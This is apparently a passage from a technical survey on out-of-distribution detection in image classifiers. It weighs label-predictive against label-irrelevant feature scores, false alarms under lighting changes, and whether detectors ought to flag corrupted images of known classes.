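In a four-dimensional test, four in-distribution (ID) classes had means of (±σ, ±σ, σ, σ), so only the first two coordinates separated them. When an out-of-distribution (OOD) group differed from an ID class only in the last two coordinates, maximum softmax probability and energy had AUROCs between 50.7% and 51.4%. When the group also differed in the first two, AUROC rose to between 73% and 80%.

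Long and colleagues conclude that no post-hoc method, meaning one applied to an already trained classifier, can detect the first kind of group. That holds only for scores based on the classifier's outputs. A distance computed on the last two coordinates would work. For σ = 1, their two shifts have lengths of 2 and 2.83, and the exact AUROC in two dimensions is

$$1-\tfrac12 e^{-\delta^2/4}$$

which gives 82% and 93%. This is the argument for scoring the label-irrelevant part at all.

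But that distance doesn't show why an input has moved. In the 128-dimensional example, suppose new lighting shifts images of known classes by 5 standard deviations along one label-irrelevant axis. If the thresholds accept 95% of ordinary ID images, the normal approximation gives these false-alarm rates.

| Score | Known classes in new lighting flagged |
|---|---|
| Full distance | 47% |
| Label-irrelevant part only | 49% |
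| Sum of the standardised parts | 33% |
| Label-predictive part only | 5% |

A new class with the same shift would be flagged at the same rates, so no threshold can improve one figure without worsening the other.

### Should a detector flag harmless changes?

Researchers disagree about whether the 49% is a failure. Mukhoti and colleagues include corrupted CIFAR-10 images in their OOD tests, so a detector scores higher if it flags a blurred or noisy photograph of a known class. They want to find inputs on which the classifier's prediction may be unreliable, and heavy corruption makes predictions less reliable. Peng and colleagues apply the same reasoning in their test with simulated sensor faults.

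Zhang and Ranganath disagree, giving the example of a factory that wants to find defective products, not working products in a new setting. Li and colleagues also argue that many users would rather have a classifier that can handle noisy images or scans from another hospital than one that rejects them. They add that convolutional networks and data augmentation are designed to make predictions insensitive to such changes, so using those predictions to detect the changes conflicts with that aim.

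The two aims can also conflict during training. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with outlier exposure. The network got better at detecting most new classes, but its accuracy fell by more than 10% on images of known classes that came from other sources or had added corruption. Wu and colleagues' method for moving OOD features out of the class subspace also uses the outlier exposure loss, so it should be checked for the same drop in accuracy.

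Most benchmarks can't show whether a detector wrongly rejects known classes whose appearance has changed, because all their ID test images resemble the training images. A detector could reject every photograph in unusual lighting without lowering its score. OpenOOD v1.5 also has a "full-spectrum" setting, which counts altered images of known classes as ID, so it penalises these false alarms. The near- and far-OOD averages reported for ActSub come from the standard setting, so we can infer little from them about how often its low-influence part would reject a known object in a new style.

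If the harmless changes are known, one can include them when estimating the mean and covariance of the label-irrelevant part. Suppose the ID images used for this step include lighting changes with a standard deviation of 5 along the lighting axis, on top of the usual noise with a standard deviation of 1. The total standard deviation is then √26 ≈ 5.1, so a shift of 5 counts as about one standard deviation instead of five. But a new class that differs only along that axis becomes equally hard to detect.

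Another option is to keep the two scores separate. A low score in the label-predictive part suggests an unfamiliar object, while a low score only in the label-irrelevant part could be a reason to check the camera or take a second photograph instead of rejecting the input. This approach lacks the single threshold that AUROC and FPR95 are based on, and it would still treat some new classes as camera problems. In Huang and colleagues' tests, for example, house numbers stood out more in the label-irrelevant part than in the label-predictive part.
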